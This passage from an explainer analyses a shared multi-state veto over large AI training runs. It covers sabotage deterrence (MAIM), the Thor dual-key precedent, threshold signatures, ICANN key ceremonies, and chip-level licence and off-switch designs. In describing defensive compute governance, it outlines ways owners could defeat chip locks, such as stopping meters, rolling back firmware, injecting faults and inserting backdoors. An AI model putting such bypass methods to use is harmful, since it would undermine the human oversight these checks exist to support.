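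Aarne and Petrie briefly consider other limits on future rulesets, such as a ban on any that favour particular states. They don't think anyone can define "favours" precisely enough for a chip to check.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Even without a lock, B and C can try to stop A's run by sabotaging it. Aarne and Petrie compare the veto with this form of deterrence by sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will disable a rival's project whenever it threatens to give the rival lasting dominance or to escape control.

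Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of escalation. Spies first find out what the rival is building. Insiders or hackers then secretly sabotage the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If this fails, the state can openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. The last step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre for protection would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would still leave it open to hackers and insiders. They therefore consider Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the default, which needs no treaty, only a shared understanding of the situation.

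A state without a key, C, can threaten to sabotage a training run by another state, A. Unlike a shared veto, this threat doesn't depend on A agreeing to use locked chips, which is its great advantage. But C must be able to find the run and damage it in time, and A must believe that C can. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes stability conditional on each side having enough visibility into the other's projects and enough capacity to sabotage them.

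The two arrangements differ when C suspects that A's new run is dangerous but isn't sure. Under MAIM, the run continues while C decides, so C is under pressure to attack on weak evidence. Under the veto, the run is on hold until C signs, which gives A a reason to explain what it is doing. C can also reverse a refusal by signing the next day if it is satisfied, but it can't undo an attack on a power plant.

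A refusal to sign is also harder to mistake for the beginning of a war. But because the refusal is open, A knows exactly whom to punish, for instance through trade, whereas a saboteur who secretly corrupts a training run may never be identified.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence of this kind but describes how it could become unstable. AI may improve surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, leaving only the threat of missiles. A working lock would let B and C stop a run without missiles, but if the same advances helped A break the lock, B and C would again have only that threat.

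The two arrangements can also support each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists joint off-switches and inspections among the measures that would make MAIM more stable. Fear of sabotage gives A a reason to accept a lock it would otherwise refuse, because B and C have less reason to attack a data centre they can stop with a signature.

### Two keys for the Thor missiles

A rough precedent is the control that Britain and the United States shared over 60 Thor nuclear missiles between 1958 and 1963. The United States supplied the missiles, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated them from bases in England. A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so each government had a physical veto. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) reconstructs the arrangements from archives and the testimony of RAF officers.

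The agreement, in the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments" and left the warheads in American ownership and custody. The wording on joint decision came from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. He explained in his *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* that the American draft would lead some people to think an attack on any ally would launch the missiles automatically. In June 1958, the US and UK Governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958) settled that the two leaders would decide by speaking to each other personally.

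The British and American vetoes were equal on paper, but the British one was physically stronger. According to Twigge and Scott, only one American took part in a launch, and it is virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British. British crews ran everything else, and they might conceivably have been able to arm the missiles themselves, since the Thors never received permissive action links.

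In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed one of the missiles by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force corrected the fault on all the missiles, and Britain later learned that a certain combination of accidents could once have launched many of them together. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently with constructive intent. B and C would be in a weaker position than the Americans were, because A's staff would run the data centres and there might be no foreign officer in the room.

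The demand for speed also weakened the American safeguard. The original plan was to store the warheads separately. Preparing a missile would then have taken 57 hours if the warheads were at the American base at Lakenheath, or 24 hours if they were at the main Thor bases. With the warheads already fitted, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 it was decided to fit them. A memorandum to the US Secretary of State had warned that American custody would then amount to "possession of one of the firing keys". Governments in an AI race could face similar pressure to approve runs in advance to avoid waiting weeks for signatures.

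The keys controlled the launch but not the preparations for it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of RAF Bomber Command had 59 of the 60 Thor missiles made ready, apparently without consulting the Americans. A veto on training runs would also leave preparations uncontrolled, since A could build data centres, collect data and improve its algorithms without anyone's signature.

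Britain's key also gave it no say over American weapons elsewhere. The United States had an estimated 5,000 warheads that could strike the Soviet Union. President Kennedy had promised to tell Macmillan before taking drastic action, but at the height of the crisis the senior official at the Foreign Office advised that this did not mean Britain would be consulted. Macmillan offered to immobilise the Thors under United Nations supervision if this would help a settlement, but Twigge and Scott found no sign that Kennedy was interested. B and C would be in much the same position if A had enough unlocked chips.

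Later British politicians understood that a promise of joint control was different from holding a key. In 1983 the government was preparing to host American cruise missiles. Michael Heseltine told Parliament that the United States would own and operate them under an agreement on joint control, whereas Thor had belonged to Britain and had dual keys (Hansard, 1983). Some members of Parliament wanted dual keys again. According to the National Security Archive, Margaret Thatcher's government tried to placate them by updating the 1958 agreement on joint decisions.

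Thor is evidence that two states can operate a shared lock for several years, but Britain and the United States were close allies with a common enemy. The arrangement was also easy to leave. At Macmillan's request, the agreement dropped the word "indefinitely" and allowed either government to withdraw after five years with six months' notice. Britain decided in July 1962 to give up the missiles, mainly because of their cost and because they would be of little use after a Soviet first strike, and the last ones were retired in August 1963.

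Suppose AI chips require signatures from three governments, A, B and C, and C withdraws from the treaty. The chips will still require three signatures. If A and B can continue without C's, C loses its veto by leaving, and A might try to drive it out. If they can't, C can leave and stop every training run that needs the signatures, which gives it a permanent veto with no obligations in return.

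## Creating, guarding and using the keys

Whether A and B can continue after C leaves depends on what the makers put into the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that the makers store each key-holder's public key in the guarantee processor when they assemble the device. The chip then checks three separate signatures on every permission. This is a multisignature, which *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* also suggests for renewing firmware. The alternative is a threshold signature, in which the three blocs combine their shares of a single private key to make one signature, and the chip stores only one public key.

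Separate signatures are simpler than joint signing. Each government creates its own keys on equipment it trusts and signs whenever it is ready. The chip can also apply different quorums to the same three public keys, whereas joint signing would require a separate key for each quorum.

### Splitting a key into shares

Threshold signatures build on a method for splitting a secret that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the private key is the number 7, and any two of the three blocs should be able to use it. Take a straight line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as

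y = 7 + 4x

and give each bloc one point on it. A gets 11 (at x = 1), B gets 15 (at x = 2) and C gets 19 (at x = 3). B and C can draw the line through their two points and read off the 7, or calculate it as 3 × 15 − 2 × 19. C can't do this alone, because a line through its one point could have any value at x = 0.

If all three blocs must take part, a parabola replaces the line, because fixing a parabola takes three points. In general, a quorum of k needs a curve whose highest power of x is k − 1. Real keys have more than 70 digits. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number, so that fewer than k shares reveal nothing about the key.

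To sign, blocs B and C have to bring their shares to one computer, and whoever controls it can copy the key, 7, and sign alone from then on. A threshold signature avoids this weakness. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes it as a joint computation that does the work of the ordinary algorithm "without combining the private/secret key in any single place".

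### Signing without assembling the key

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one way to do this. It works because computing a Schnorr signature only involves multiplying the private key by a number and adding a random number to the result. Anyone can calculate the multiplier from the message and some public values.

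Suppose the multiplier is 10, so the signature needs 10 × 7 = 70 plus a random amount to hide it. B works out 10 × 3 × 15 = 450 and C works out 10 × (−2) × 19 = −380, which add up to 70. Before sending their results, B adds a secret random number, 21, and C adds another, 34. They send 471 and −346, which add up to 125. Nobody has calculated the 7, and an outsider who doesn't know the random numbers can't work it out.

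FROST takes two rounds:

1. Each signer picks fresh random numbers and publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the numbers without revealing them.
2. A coordinator sends every signer the message and all the commitments, and each signer returns its part of the signature.

The coordinator then adds up the parts. The result passes the same check as a signature by a single signer, so the chip needs no special code to check it.

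A signer must never use a random number twice. If B used 21 again with a multiplier of 12, it would send 561, which is 90 more than its earlier 471. The multiplier has gone up by 2, so dividing 90 by 2 gives 45, or 3 × 15, which reveals B's share.

If one of the chosen signers refuses or sends a wrong value, FROST produces no signature. The coordinator can identify who sent a wrong value and start again with a different group of signers. When all three blocs must sign, there is no other group, so any bloc can veto a signature by refusing.

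A trusted dealer could create the shares by choosing the line and handing out the points, but the dealer would know the key, and rival states are unlikely to agree on one. Instead, each bloc can choose its own secret line and give each of the others one point on it. Each bloc then adds up the points it holds. The sums lie on a new line, whose value at x = 0 is the sum of three numbers, of which each bloc knows only its own. Connolly and colleagues mention joint generation as an option but leave it outside their specification.

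FROST is a published specification but not an official standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened its call for threshold schemes in January 2026 to collect reference material for later recommendations. By October, NIST had listed 60 numbered proposals, including FROST and many for tasks other than signing. It had not yet confirmed deadlines for the full submissions.

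### Showing who signed and admitting a new state

Separate signatures show which governments approved something, but a joint signature from two of three blocs doesn't show which two. Suppose inspectors find a hidden data centre in C running on a secret extension of the old rules. If the extension has a joint signature, each bloc could blame the others.

A joint key makes it easier to add a fourth bloc, D, but separate signatures give D a more secure veto. With a joint key, the existing holders can make new shares of the same private key for four parties, and the public key in the chips stays the same. However, D has to trust that A, B and C have destroyed their old shares, because it can't check and those shares would still let them sign without D. With separate signatures, every chip needs an update that adds D's public key, but once the chips require D's signature, the other blocs can't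 bypass D.

The blocs can also combine the two methods. Each bloc has its own public key in the chips and splits the matching private key among several of its officers. The chip checks three signatures, however many officers helped produce each one.

### The internet's root key

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation, already guards the root key of the domain name system in this way. The system turns names such as example.org into network addresses, and the list at the top of it is called the root zone. The root key signs working keys, which in turn sign the root zone so that computers can detect forged answers.

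The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), the part of ICANN's work that covers the root zone, sets out the rules in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). Staff create the key at a planned ceremony, inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with a private key without revealing it. They put encrypted backups into numbered tamper-evident bags and carry two to each site. If they lose track of a bag on the way, they must treat the key as compromised and never use it.

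Three of seven "crypto officers" must insert their smartcards to activate the HSM. These officers come from organisations unconnected with ICANN or Verisign, the company that holds the working keys. The policy sets the PIN of every card to 11223344, so the protection comes from the cards, the safes and the people in the room. Seven other representatives hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups. Any five can restore that key, and each of the seven must prove once a year that they still have their share.

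ICANN usually holds four ceremonies a year and at each one normally signs the working keys for three months, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure* provides for an administrator, people who control the safes, and internal and external witnesses. ICANN publishes the script and streams the ceremony live.

A, B and C could each follow a similar procedure, with officials from the other two watching. The witnesses' main job would be to ensure that nobody replaced a public key on its way to the chip factory. Each government would read out the hash of its public key, and all three would check it against the key that the chipmakers load. Whenever a government later signed a permission, it would log the time, the officers present and the permission's hash, and send a copy to the other two.

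### When officers can't attend

Suppose each bloc has one officer, who is absent 10% of the time. All three can sign only

0.9³ = 0.729

or 73% of the time. If each bloc instead has five officers and needs any three, the chance that enough of them are available is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.9914

All three blocs can then sign 97% of the time (0.9914³). Splitting the key this way also makes it harder to steal, because a thief needs three officers' shares instead of one.

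The calculation assumes that officers are absent independently of each other and that the equipment works. In 2020, ICANN had trouble with both. On 11 February, the day before its 40th ceremony, staff found a fault that locked them out of one of the safes in California. Davies (2020) announced the delay in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* and said that ICANN might move the ceremony to its duplicate site in Virginia. The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith drilled out the lock. By 15 February the safe was open, and Davies (2020) was arranging to start the ceremony at midnight UTC, about three days late.

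Then the pandemic kept officers everywhere from travelling. Without another ceremony, computers that check the root zone's signatures would have begun to reject them in July 2020, according to Domain Incite. ICANN's staff could have forced open the boxes containing the officers' credentials, perhaps with a locksmith, which InfoQ (2020) called the least desirable but most likely plan. Instead, four officers sent the keys to their boxes to staff, who stood in for them at the ceremony on 23 April, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*.

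This was sensible for the internet, since everyone involved wanted the signatures to continue. But ICANN could do it only because the complete root key was in its own building and the three-of-seven rule just controlled access to it. If the HSMs of all three blocs were in A's territory, A could bypass the access controls in the same way. Each bloc therefore has to keep its private key in its own territory.

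ICANN also planned to sign nine months' worth of working keys at the April ceremony, enough to last until the end of March 2021. Governments could do the same with operating licences, so that a pandemic wouldn't shut down their chips. This would protect ordinary services, but C would have no veto over them for nine months, because it can't refuse a renewal it has already signed. Permissions for large training runs can wait for a meeting, so there is much less reason to sign those early.

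### Replacing a lost or stolen key

If a thief copies one officer's share, the bloc can change the shares without changing the key. In the line example, each holder adds the matching value from a second line that passes through zero, such as y = 5x. The shares change from 11, 15 and 19 to 16, 25 and 34, but the key is still 7. Combining B's old share with C's new one gives 3 × 15 − 2 × 34 = −23, which is not the key. Brandão and Peralta ask everyone who submits a threshold scheme to discuss recovery methods like this, because an attacker may compromise the holders one after another. The honest holders have to delete their old shares, or the thief could still collect enough of them to compute the key.

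If the thief has the whole private key, the chips need a new public key, and replacing one can take many months. For the root zone, IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* records that ICANN published the replacement for its current root key on 11 January 2025 and set the switch for 11 October 2026. Most of those 21 months are to give computers around the world time to add the new key before ICANN stops signing with the old one. In July 2026 ICANN said that, of the computers that report which key they trust, more than 95% had adopted the new one.

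Locked chips could switch faster, because their rulesets expire. If rulesets last three months, every chip still running under a current ruleset would have the new key within about three months. But the update needs C's signature. If C has lost its key in a fire and has no working backup, it can't sign the update, and a system that requires all three signatures can't replace the key. Each bloc could therefore have a second public key in the chips, used only to replace the first. It would keep the matching private key in a different place, perhaps split among officers who never handle ordinary permissions.

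Theft is harder to notice than loss. If A secretly copies C's private key, C can go on signing as before and may not notice anything wrong. A still can't start a large run without B's signature, but the theft removes C's veto, and B might sign believing that C had agreed. As a simple precaution, B can ask C directly before signing.

### Removing a state that leaves

If C leaves an agreement between A, B and C, the other two need to update the chips to remove C's public key. If every change takes all three signatures, C has to sign its own removal. A joint key with a quorum of three has the same problem, because A and B can't make new shares without C's. If the quorum is two, A and B can make new shares without C, and C's old share is then useless unless C gets another old share from one of them.

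The treaty could require each state, when it joins, to sign a file authorizing its own removal and leave it with a trustee. The trustee would release the file only after the state had given notice and a waiting period had passed. But anyone who obtains the file can cancel that state's veto, so it needs as much protection as a private key. Designing the chips to accept the file only with a fresh signature from the trustee could reduce this danger, but the governments would then have to guard the trustee's key too.

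Because the trustee acts only on C's own notice, A can't get C removed by accusing it of breaking the treaty. But C can stop cooperating without giving notice, which could cause a deadlock. States that want the veto mainly as protection from A would probably prefer that risk to the risk of being removed on A's accusation.

### Exposing two conflicting permissions

A state could also misuse its own key, as C does when it secretly extends the old rules. The serial numbers that Aarne and Petrie suggest would help expose this. Suppose C's signing device gives the new rules number 41. If C then secretly signs an extension, that signature is number 42, and its next public signature is number 43. The other states see the gap and ask for number 42.

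If C got its device to use 41 twice, the two signed files together would prove that C had cheated. But someone would first have to find the second file, so the device should also refuse to sign conflicting versions.

Both protections fail if C has a copy of its private key outside the device. The witnesses at the ceremony would need to be confident that no such copy exists, but C would be reluctant to let foreigners inspect the device that holds its key. Restoring an old backup may also set C's counter back to 40, which would let C use 41 again. To prevent this, the backup device would have to get the latest number from the other governments' logs before signing anything.

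### Signatures that outlast today's computers

The public keys may stay in the chips for many years. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers, and a powerful enough one could calculate a private key from a public key of the types now in common use. Its owner could then sign for all three blocs without stealing their private keys. Brandão and Peralta list RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, which include the kind FROST makes, as vulnerable to quantum computers.

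ICANN can accept the risk of quantum forgery for longer than a chip maker can, because it can replace both its key and its algorithm. Its current policy requires a 2,048-bit RSA key, which ICANN expects to use for about five years. In early 2026 it consulted the public on a change of algorithm and received 12 submissions, ranging from broad support to technical concerns, according to ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026). A chip can also receive a new algorithm in an update, but it has to check the signature on that update with the old algorithm. Once a quantum computer can forge the old signatures, attackers can send their own updates. The permanent part of the chip therefore needs a quantum-resistant algorithm from the start.

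NIST has standardised several signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions. LMS and XMSS also require the signer to keep track of which one-time keys it has used. Restoring an old backup could make it reuse one, which might let an attacker forge a signature.

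Joint signing with these algorithms is less mature. NIST's list includes several threshold versions of ML-DSA and a few based on hash functions, but they are still proposals. With separate signatures, each government can use ordinary ML-DSA or SLH-DSA now, and the chip's only extra work is checking three signatures instead of one. The governments could also choose different algorithms, so that a mathematical breakthrough against one algorithm wouldn't let an attacker forge all three signatures. A bloc that also wants to split its key among officers could follow ICANN's example for now and keep the whole key in an HSM that needs three of five smartcards to operate.

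## Building the permission check into the chip

Data-centre AI chips already check a signature every time they start. Before an Nvidia H100 loads its firmware, a small security device confirms that Nvidia signed it, a step known as secure boot. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) quotes an Nvidia product brief that also lists rollback protection, which prevents the chip from returning to old firmware. The H100 can also report on its own state. A 2024 RAND Corporation report by Kulp and colleagues, which Ansari summarises, describes counters that track FLOP, data traffic and power use, and keys that Nvidia fuses into each chip as the basis for signed attestation reports.

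Hardware licences are also sold commercially. Intel On Demand, for example, keeps some processor features switched off until the customer has a licence for them.

The firmware doesn't check for a government's permission, and the security features aren't built to withstand the chip's owner. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expects the extra functions to take moderate effort and the physical security to be the main difficulty. It estimates that the work would take leading firms 18 months to four years. Commercial versions of these security features typically can't stop a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Under a shared veto, that attacker could be the government of the country where the chips are.

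This makes the veto more demanding than export control, which is what engineers designed most of these locks for. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends firmware locks on exported chips even if they aren't perfectly secure, because they only have to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. But if A's government wanted to escape the veto, it could try to break the locks on every chip in the country at once.

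### One licence from request to expiry

Offline licensing, the simplest design, enforces an operating licence without a live connection to the chip. CNAS and RAND both described the idea in January 2024, and Petrie then worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update.

Take one of the 100,000 chips that belong to the company in A. With three governments signing, a licence for it would go through these steps:

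1. The chip starts, and secure boot checks the firmware. The firmware then writes a request that contains the chip's unique device number and a fresh random number.
2. The company sends the request to A, B and C. They agree on an allowance, add it to the file, and each sign the same file.
3. The firmware checks that the file names this chip, contains the random number it has just made, and grants a sensible allowance. It then checks the three signatures against the three public keys it holds.
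4. If everything matches, the firmware adds the allowance to a meter and the chip works normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops, and the firmware writes a new request.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Every AI chip can count them, and the count roughly tracks running time. His example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last almost eight days at an illustrative speed of 1.5 billion cycles per second.

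In Petrie's design, a chip without a valid licence does no computation. In the version by Kulp and colleagues, it runs at 1% of its normal performance. At that rate, the company's 29-day training run would take almost eight years.

An owner might try to stop the meter from counting. Most chips probably have several clocks, and the firmware could compare them to detect this. Petrie adds that a mismatch has to carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current allowance, because otherwise the owner could keep trying.

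### From one signature to three

Petrie designed the licence for a single regulator and suggested several signatures mainly as protection against a stolen key. Each licence could require signatures from all the regulators or from a fraction of them, such as two thirds. The firmware needs only a small change to store three public keys instead of one and repeat the same check three times. It must count different keys rather than signatures, so that A can't meet the requirement by signing three times.

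The bigger problem is that the governments' public keys are part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any firmware that the manufacturer has signed. If the manufacturer is in A, A's government could order it to sign a version that needs only A's permission, or nobody's. B and C would still have their private keys, but the chips would no longer check their signatures. Rollback protection wouldn't help, because the new version would have a higher number than the old one.

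Petrie recognises that the manufacturer's signing key needs as much protection as the regulator's, and that an employee could slip a back door into an official release. This is an ordinary security problem when there is one regulator in the manufacturer's own country, but among rival states it undermines the veto. A firmware update probably can't fix this on existing chips, because their secure boot checks only for the manufacturer's signature. New chips could require all three governments' signatures on firmware as well as on licences.

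### Used licences and old firmware

The random number prevents the company from using a licence twice, because the chip generates a new number for each permission request and the old licence won't match it.

Petrie's basic version gives each licence a serial number instead of using the random number. The chip stores the highest number it has used and accepts only higher ones. This lets an owner load several licences ahead of time, but its security depends on where the chip stores that record. If the chip uses ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory, use up licence 12, restore the old copy and use licence 12 again. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, because the old copy also has a valid signature.

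The record is safer in fuses, which the chip can burn but nobody can restore. Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence uses one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences and more than eight with monthly ones. Switching off a chip also wastes the rest of its allowance, so every unplanned restart uses up another fuse. Petrie proposes issuing larger allowances less often, but that gives B and C fewer chances to refuse.

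Random numbers avoid the shortage of fuses and prevent anyone from stockpiling licences, since nobody can sign a request that the chip hasn't made yet. However, a chip can't restart without fresh signatures from three governments. Petrie suggests that the regulator sign at once for chips it has already approved. But a private key that signs automatically at any hour can't stay in a safe between ceremonies. The governments could copy ICANN, which uses a well-guarded key to sign a working key every few months. The firmware would then have to check the working key's credentials as well as the licence.

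If the governments use serial numbers instead, they need another defence against stockpiling. Petrie proposes that, before signing more licences, they ask for an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

Running old firmware that has no licence check is another way around the check. Rollback protection guards against this by keeping a minimum version number in secure memory that can only go up. The factory can raise the minimum on new chips, but on chips already sold, the owner has to install the update and raise it. The chip could then attest the new minimum to the governments.

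Even so, a flawed release can remain useful to a cheat for years. Suppose a chip's minimum version is 7, and version 8 has a loophole that version 9 fixes. The owner can still install version 8, because the manufacturer signed it and 8 is above 7. The governments can prevent this at the next renewal by refusing to sign until the chip attests a minimum of 9. Short licences therefore help enforce security updates as well as the veto.

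### Clocks that the owner can't turn back

A cycle meter doesn't track the date. If the company in A stores an unused licence in February and switches the chip off, the chip can still do its eight days of work in July. Enforcing a rule that expires on 31 March, as in the renewal disputes described earlier, therefore requires a chip that can track the date.

A calendar clock is also harder to protect than a cycle meter. Slowing the meter gains the owner nothing, because the same ticks drive the chip, which slows in proportion. But if the owner stops the clock, the chip can keep running at full speed after its permission should have expired. The clock therefore needs protection from the owner and its own power supply, which has to last through shipping and storage.

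A chip could also get the date from the governments that hold the keys. It would send each government a random number and receive it back with the date and a signature, then count clock cycles to keep time from there. The owner could delay the reply to set the chip's clock behind, but the chip can time the wait and reject a slow answer. Getting the date this way would make a restart depend on the governments' servers, much as random-number licences do.

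### A permission for one particular run

FlexHEG is meant to limit what a chip works on, which an offline licence doesn't do. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without destroying the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that the guarantee processor, inside its secure enclosure, accept a new ruleset only if enough key-holders have signed it. The manufacturer could then no longer change the rules alone, unless it had built in another way to do so.

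To enforce a permission, the guarantee processor must be able to withhold something the job needs. In Petrie and Aarne's strongest design, it controls an interlock, a component through which all data and instructions for the AI chip must pass. The company loads its signed file, and the guarantee processor checks the three signatures. If they are valid, it sets up the encrypted connections that the file allows and lets the job's data through. If C hasn't signed, the chips in the cluster can't read each other's messages. The interlock can work without its engineers knowing the AI chip's internal design, so the chip's designer has to reveal few secrets, and engineers can adapt the interlock to new chips more quickly.

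Designers must trade speed against visibility when deciding where to put the interlock. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips, and 128 over the route to the wider network. An interlock next to the memory could monitor almost everything the chip does, but it would have to handle more than 20 times as much data as one at the network connection. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the memory traffic would take about 11% of the chip's computing power.

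They see the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, as a promising place for the permission check. It already handles the server's traffic and often encrypts it, and replacing it doesn't require redesigning the AI chip. Amazon uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers and fits them to Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips.

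Data that neighbouring chips send each other directly doesn't pass through a network card, so all 72 chips in an NVL72 could work together without the card detecting that traffic. This matters less for a limit on large runs, because the rack would need about 22 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP even if each chip were five times as fast as the H100 in the earlier example. It matters more if the rules concern what the chips compute, or if someone brings the results out of many racks by a route that bypasses the card.

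The guarantee processor could also be one of the 10 to 40 small processors that Nvidia reportedly puts on each of its AI chips. Some of these have full access to the chip, including its memory, and are harder to tamper with because they are on the same piece of silicon. But Nvidia would have to help with the firmware and sign it, and outsiders would find it harder to inspect than a separate, openly published design.

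That is a serious drawback for B and C, who have to trust that the guarantee processor has no back door. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest giving each AI chip three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, an idea that suits three rival blocs particularly well. The processors would run the same program and settle disagreements by majority vote.

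If each bloc supplied one processor, no bloc could add a back door that worked alone. But the voting rule would raise the same problem as the quorum for signatures. Under a majority vote, processors from B and C could stop A's chips, or those from A and B could approve a run that C had refused to sign. If all three had to agree, a hidden fault in C's processor could disable A's data centres even after C had signed. Petrie and Aarne mention this danger of sabotage in a footnote.

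### An interim version and the wait for new hardware

A weaker form of control over individual runs may be possible without new hardware. Trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor, can produce a signed record of the software that a company loaded for training. This record can't stop the company from running something else on other chips. Petrie and Aarne propose combining it with firmware licences, so that auditors renew a chip's licence only after seeing acceptable records of its recent work. C could then respond to a forbidden run at the next renewal, but couldn't prevent it from starting.

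In April 2025, Nvidia's early-access version of the records covered only one server with an AMD or Intel main processor at a time, but a training run on 100,000 chips involves thousands of servers.

Building flexHEG into the AI chips would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to add it to all the leading designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI, for the new chips to make the previous generation useless for frontier work. If manufacturers began in October 2026, the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

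Their goal was to have flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, because they expected developers to keep using the data centres built between 2025 and 2030. They were therefore interested in parts that a data centre can add to chips it already has. They guessed that developers would accept 1–2% higher costs in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% if leaders strongly supported the system.

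### Thousands of locks on one chip

FlexHEG and firmware licensing both have points where one successful attack unlocks the whole chip. For example, if an attacker disturbs the power supply while secure boot is checking the signature, the chip may accept false firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the permission check across the chip in thousands of small security blocks.

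Each block controls something that the chip can't do without. It might add numbers, or send packets of data left or right according to the first digit of their address. When the chip starts, every block has an allowance of zero and does nothing. Each block makes a 128-bit random number from electrical noise, and a small processor on the chip collects the numbers and sends them out. Each block receives a signed licence in return, checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each operation then uses up one unit of that allowance.

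An attacker who disables one block gains very little, because the others still stop the chip. Petrie estimates that the attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Each block would be tiny, at roughly 40,000 transistors, because a compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

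The blocks also do not need a calendar clock or rollback protection. A licence works only for the latest random number, switching the chip off resets the allowance to zero, and the check is in the circuits rather than in firmware that an owner could replace.

Fixed circuits create a problem for a shared veto, however, because Petrie would build the public keys permanently into each block to prevent accidental or deliberate changes. Nobody could replace C's key if it were stolen, add a key for D, or remove C's key if C left the treaty. One joint public key would suit these blocks better than three separate ones, because the governments can redistribute shares of a joint key without changing the chips. But they could no longer see who had signed, and a stolen joint key would still unlock every chip that used it. Using a different key for each batch of chips, as Petrie suggests, would limit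 the damage.

The number of signatures would also be very large. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences a day for every block, which makes two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. His total of 36 trillion over five years is ten times too high, but the chance of a random number repeating is negligible either way. Only machines could sign at this rate. One signature could cover all the blocks on a chip, but each block would then need extra circuits to confirm that its own random number was included.

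With two licences a day, C's refusal would take effect within hours instead of months. A broken network cable could have the same effect, so Petrie recommends licences that last for days and emergency ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or carrying the files by hand. Secure data centres would also have to send out unreadable random data regularly, and they might object because someone could hide stolen information in it.

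Thousands of blocks don't protect against a weakness they all share. A design error, a stolen private key or a mathematical advance could open them all at once. Petrie would therefore mix several designs on one chip. Some blocks could use quantum-resistant signatures, while others would share a secret key with the authoriser. Secret keys would be a problem for rival states, since state A could try to extract B's and C's secrets from the chips in its own data centres.

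He also describes a block that uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in it and gives the authoriser a copy. Each request names 50 of the bits, and a valid licence must contain their values. After 100 monthly licences, someone who had recorded them all would know up to 5,000 bits, and so about 25 of the next 50. Guessing the rest could take 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

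The off-switches limit how much a chip works but do not identify which run it is working on. In their current form, they would give B and C the blanket veto, with its harm to hospitals and chatbots, unless another mechanism such as flexHEG identified the run. Petrie mentions approval of particular workloads as a possible extension.

### What engineers have built

| | Firmware licences | FlexHEG | Embedded off-switches |
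|---|---|---|---|
| What the hardware checks | A licence for one chip and a number of cycles | The signed permission, the ruleset and the data entering and leaving the chip | A fresh licence for every block |
| Where one failure could open the lock | Manufacturer's signing key, secure boot or the meter | Guarantee processor or its enclosure | Signing keys or a flaw common to all blocks |
| Can existing chips use it? | Probably, through an update | Partly, with a new network card or another added part | No |
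| Cost in performance | Probably small, no measurement | About 0.5% to encrypt network traffic and 3% for links to neighbouring chips; the full interlock is unmeasured | About 0.5% of chip area; effect on speed unmeasured |
| Time needed | Up to a year, by Petrie's 2024 estimate | 3.7–7.9 years if built in, less if added later | Years, because it needs new chips |
| Built so far | The security features it relies on | A prototype that measures power use | Nothing beyond a paper design |
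| Ansari's rating | Near-term on existing security features; needs research to resist a state | Requires research and development | Requires research and development |

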